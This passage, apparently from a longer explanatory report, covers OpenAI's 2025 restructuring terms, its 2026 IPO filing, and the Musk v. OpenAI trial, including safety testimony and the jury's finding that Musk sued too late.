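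Microsoft therefore owned slightly more of the company than the charity that controls it. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out this arrangement and the safety conditions, which closely match Delaware's:

- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
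- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must have no seat on the PBC's board.
- The PBC must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
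- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission.

These terms partly meet the test that Hedley, Calvin and their colleagues had set in May. By law, the mission comes first only on safety and security. The Foundation can fire directors, but the agreement gives it no direct power to fire executives. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Hedley, Calvin and two colleagues called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission. They regretted that the duty to put the mission first did not clearly cover other decisions where it might conflict with profit, such as lobbying.

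They were most worried that, with one exception, the same people sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC. A director who has come to think mainly about the PBC's success is unlikely to use his position at the nonprofit to remove himself from the PBC's board. The attorneys general required annual training on the two sets of duties, but the PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

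Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. This looks like a smaller danger for now. If votes are proportional to the October stakes and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for it, which is impossible without Microsoft.

The promise to help a safer rival remains in a weak form. The PBC must publish the Charter as the principles it will use, but Hedley and his colleagues noted that the promise is not in the PBC's founding certificate, where it would be legally binding. The nonprofit no longer has the exclusive right to govern AGI.

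It is hard to judge whether the Foundation got a fair price, because it gave up all profits above the caps and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those caps. Its stake is much larger than the $30 billion reported in January 2025. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. A tenfold rise from the October valuation would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. Hedley and his colleagues feared that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public needed caution.

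Other critics were harsher. Weissman called the new arrangement "impermissible", and Toberoff said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal. OpenAI did not answer questions from the news site CalMatters about how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

### Ownership and control in 2026

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a possible stock market listing. O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not decided when to go ahead and said "it may be a while". CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported that a group of state attorneys general had already asked the SEC to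 examine OpenAI's filings closely for conflicts of interest and dealings with executives.

At that value, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion, but the Foundation's percentage shrinks whenever the PBC issues shares to others. Its control does not shrink in the same way, because under the October terms, people who buy ordinary shares in a listing would have no say in appointing directors. The PBC would generally need the Foundation's approval to create new shares that carried that right. The Foundation loses its power over appointments only if its own board decides to give up its Class N shares.

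## How did the lawsuit end, and what did the trial show about safety?

Musk continued his lawsuit after OpenAI completed its restructuring. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. At a hearing on January 7, 2026, she said there was "plenty of evidence" suggesting that OpenAI's leaders had promised to keep the nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). On January 15 she sent most of the disputed claims to a jury.

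### The ruling of January 2026

The judge first had to decide whether a donor could bring this kind of case. OpenAI relied on an older rule that generally let only attorneys general and people with a special interest in a charitable trust enforce it. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she followed a newer rule that treats the person who created the trust as having such an interest. She also held that Musk did not lose his right to sue by donating through intermediaries, because they had passed on the money as he advised.

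Whether Musk had created a trust at all was a harder question. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk's donations were general gifts, while Musk said he had given them on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found enough conflicting evidence to require a trial, but she did not find that Musk was right.

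Some of the strongest evidence for Musk came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, when he and Altman were assuring Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they were turning it into a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company, three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

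The notes are good evidence that Brockman was less committed than he let Musk believe, but weaker evidence of a settled plot, since days later he was still writing that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". They also don't show what terms Musk had attached to his gifts, most of which he had already made.

In a March 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge thought a jury could infer from this and other evidence that Microsoft knew it was helping OpenAI break its duties. She dismissed two other claims against Microsoft.

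OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The ruling had also let two fraud claims go forward, but they did not appear on the jury's verdict form. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, lists the three claims that did:

- breach of charitable trust, against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation;
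- unjust enrichment, meaning that someone unfairly kept a benefit at Musk's expense, against the same three and the PBC;
- aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, against Microsoft.

### What Musk asked for

The day after the ruling, Musk's lawyers asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). They based the range on calculations by the economist C. Paul Wazzan. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits, reported that Musk sought $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft. These sums were far larger than Musk's donations because he was asking for disgorgement, in which defendants hand over what they gained rather than repay what the plaintiff lost.

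Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* later put the claim at $150 billion. Punitive damages, which Musk also wanted but Wazzan's range left out, might explain part of the difference. But $134 billion is the best-supported maximum. Wazzan was still using it on the day of the verdict, according to Daniel Schrager, who covered the case for the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

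In April, Musk asked for any money to go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him. This made it harder to portray the suit as an attempt to enrich himself, although a payment that large would still have hurt a competitor of xAI. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo OpenAI's for-profit status.

### The case each side made

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, with jury selection. Musk, the first witness, warned that AI could end up "killing us all" if people out for profit controlled it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI countered that he had been comfortable with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it.

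Connie Loizos's TechCrunch article of May 6 was about Brockman's account of that struggle for control. Altman gave a similar account the following week. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he said that Musk had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted his control to pass to his children after his death. Altman said it was difficult to "wrap my head around" the charge that he had stolen a charity, and repeated OpenAI's argument that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money.

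OpenAI's lawyers again argued that Musk had donated without conditions. TechCrunch noted that no witness named specific restrictions on the donations. This was a serious weakness in Musk's case, because the law treats a general gift differently from a gift for a specific purpose. Musk had described his two terms in a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial), but he needed other evidence that OpenAI had accepted them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments violated any commitment.

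Musk's lawyers spent much of their cross-examination of Altman on his honesty and finances. They pointed out that OpenAI did business with companies he had a stake in, including the payments company Stripe, the chipmaker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Jurors also heard that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

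### The testimony on safety

Safety mattered at the trial because it was part of the charity's mission and because several witnesses said that Altman had misled people about it. The trial did not broadly examine whether OpenAI's technology was safe. When Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers said existential risk was outside the scope of the case.

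TechCrunch ran an article on OpenAI's safety record in May. Much of the testimony on that subject came on May 7, when jurors heard from a former safety employee, a former director and an expert on nonprofits. The local news site Piedmont Exedra described the day in detail.

Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She said the company came to focus less on research and more on products while she was there. In late 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team. OpenAI also broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. The company let the staff look for other jobs there, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and she left. She told the jury that it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without such work.

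Campbell appears to be Rosemary Campbell, one of the twelve former employees behind the brief that the judge refused in 2025. If so, at least one of them eventually testified. Her evidence was more useful at trial than in a brief, because the jury had to weigh facts and OpenAI's lawyers could question her.

They asked her whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, like that OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI has a point, since the most advanced systems are hard to study without the computers to build them. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI had to dissolve the safety teams, since a company that needs a lot of money can still choose to spend some of it on safety research.

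### Altman's dismissal and the safety reviews

Jurors also heard from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman in November 2023. In a recorded deposition, McCauley said the board was concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies, and about complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had also come to doubt that the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for safety to rise.

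One complaint concerned the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. According to a summary by AI Directory, she said this was false. Fortune (2026) described a text exchange from the days of Altman's dismissal in which he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

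David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as a paid expert on nonprofits. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion rested on assumptions that Molo still had to prove, so it is not independent evidence that the events happened.

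Schizer also said that the nonprofit had given up a lot of value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft replied that the Foundation's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that the Foundation could have had more.

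The directors' testimony also matters to the debate over nonprofit control. McCauley said OpenAI's original structure was designed to resist pressure from investors, but depended on management keeping the board informed. Under the October 2025 terms, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, but the committee also needs to know when a model has a problem. The testimony is much stronger evidence of distrust between Altman and some of his colleagues than of danger from any particular model.

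### Musk's own safety record

OpenAI's lawyers countered Musk's claim that he was defending safety by pointing to his own company, xAI. Under cross-examination, they also asked him about having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". He admitted that he didn't know what safety cards were, although xAI publishes them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. Developers use these documents to report a model's risks and the tests they have run on it.

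Tim Fernholz's April 30 TechCrunch article reported that OpenAI's side asked Musk whether xAI had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to build its chatbot Grok from OpenAI's models. Musk said that this was common in the industry and, when pressed, admitted that xAI had "partly" done so.

This evidence hurt Musk's credibility, but it was not a defense of OpenAI, because how carefully Musk ran xAI has no bearing on whether Altman broke the terms of a charitable gift.

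### How the jury reached its verdict

The jury consisted of six women and three men. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reported eleven days of live testimony, more than twenty witnesses and hundreds of exhibits. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late.

The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge. She had said beforehand that she would probably follow it on the deadline question, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. She had also decided to settle any remedies herself, and was already hearing evidence on them while the jury deliberated. Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict.

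Chakraborty's account of the verdict form shows how the jurors could finish so quickly:

1. They decided that the statute of limitations barred the charitable-trust claim. The form then told them to skip the questions about who was at fault.
2. They decided that the statute of limitations also barred the unjust-enrichment claim.
3. Because they had answered yes both times, the form told them to skip everything else.

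The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the charitable-trust claim.

### The deadline

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. Both periods began when he discovered the alleged wrong or had good reason to. He filed the federal suit on August 5, 2024, so the charitable-trust claim was too late if he knew enough to sue before August 5, 2021, and the unjust-enrichment claim if he knew enough before August 5, 2022.

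The January order describes several earlier events that OpenAI could use against him:

- In 2017, by his own later testimony, Musk began to suspect that he was being "swindled".
- In August 2018, Altman sent him a draft of the terms for the capped-profit company. Musk did not reply.
- In March 2019, when OpenAI announced the company, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.
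- In July 2019, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment.
- In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment the same month.

All of this happened before either cutoff. It also happened before February 2021, which would have been the cutoff if the three years had counted back from Musk's abandoned state lawsuit of February 2024.

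Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how far it was going. He said that the capped-profit company had not alarmed him because its returns were limited, and that Altman had reassured him after he complained about Microsoft in 2020. Some evidence supported his argument. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", but the nonprofit would receive a share only after returns passed a cap "north of $250 billion". OpenAI had also moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the business. Gonzalez Rogers had seen no evidence that Altman told Musk about the size of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

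Before the trial, Musk said he discovered the wrongdoing in 2023, when OpenAI announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. At trial, he said he realized it in 2022, while OpenAI was preparing for that deal. The Ringer (2026) reported that he described three "phases" of growing awareness, the last beginning around 2022. Finet wrote that a discovery in 2022 would have made both claims timely, but the unjust enrichment claim would have been timely only if the discovery came on or after August 5 of that year.

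The jury did not say exactly when Musk knew enough. The jurors only had to find that his claims were too late, and he could have missed the deadline because he had good reason to investigate and didn't. Finet took the verdict to mean that Musk had known before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit, which goes further than the verdict form.

### What the jury never decided

The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman breached it, or whether anyone was unjustly enriched. It made no finding on Microsoft's role. It also did not rule on two of OpenAI's other defenses: laches, which bars a claim when an unreasonable delay has harmed the other side, and "unclean hands", which can bar a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the matter. OpenAI based the unclean hands defense on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival business,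 according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The verdict also did not cover the claims that Gonzalez Rogers had set aside for later, including the antitrust and false-advertising claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk.

### Musk's objection and the appeal

Musk complained that the judge and jury never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, and that the result set a precedent for looting charities.

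Musk was right that the court had not cleared OpenAI of his accusations. But a filing deadline is more than a technicality when investors have put billions of dollars into a company while a donor waited to challenge its structure. The precedent is also narrower than he suggested. The verdict was about what one donor knew and when, so it would not stop another donor who sued promptly.

Musk also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Her record in the case makes that hard to believe. In January she could have accepted OpenAI's argument that Musk had sued too late, but she left the question to a jury. Both sides had also agreed in advance to the instructions on the verdict form.

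She accepted the verdict in court the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Her acceptance makes an appeal difficult, because appeals courts usually defer to a trial court's findings of fact, and the date when Musk had reason to sue is largely a question of fact. He would have a better chance if he could show that the judge made a legal error, for example in explaining to the jury when the time limit for suing began.

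The Decoder's headline says Musk "appeals", but the article reports only that he said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Appeals there often take a year or more, so a ruling by December 2026 would have been unusually fast.
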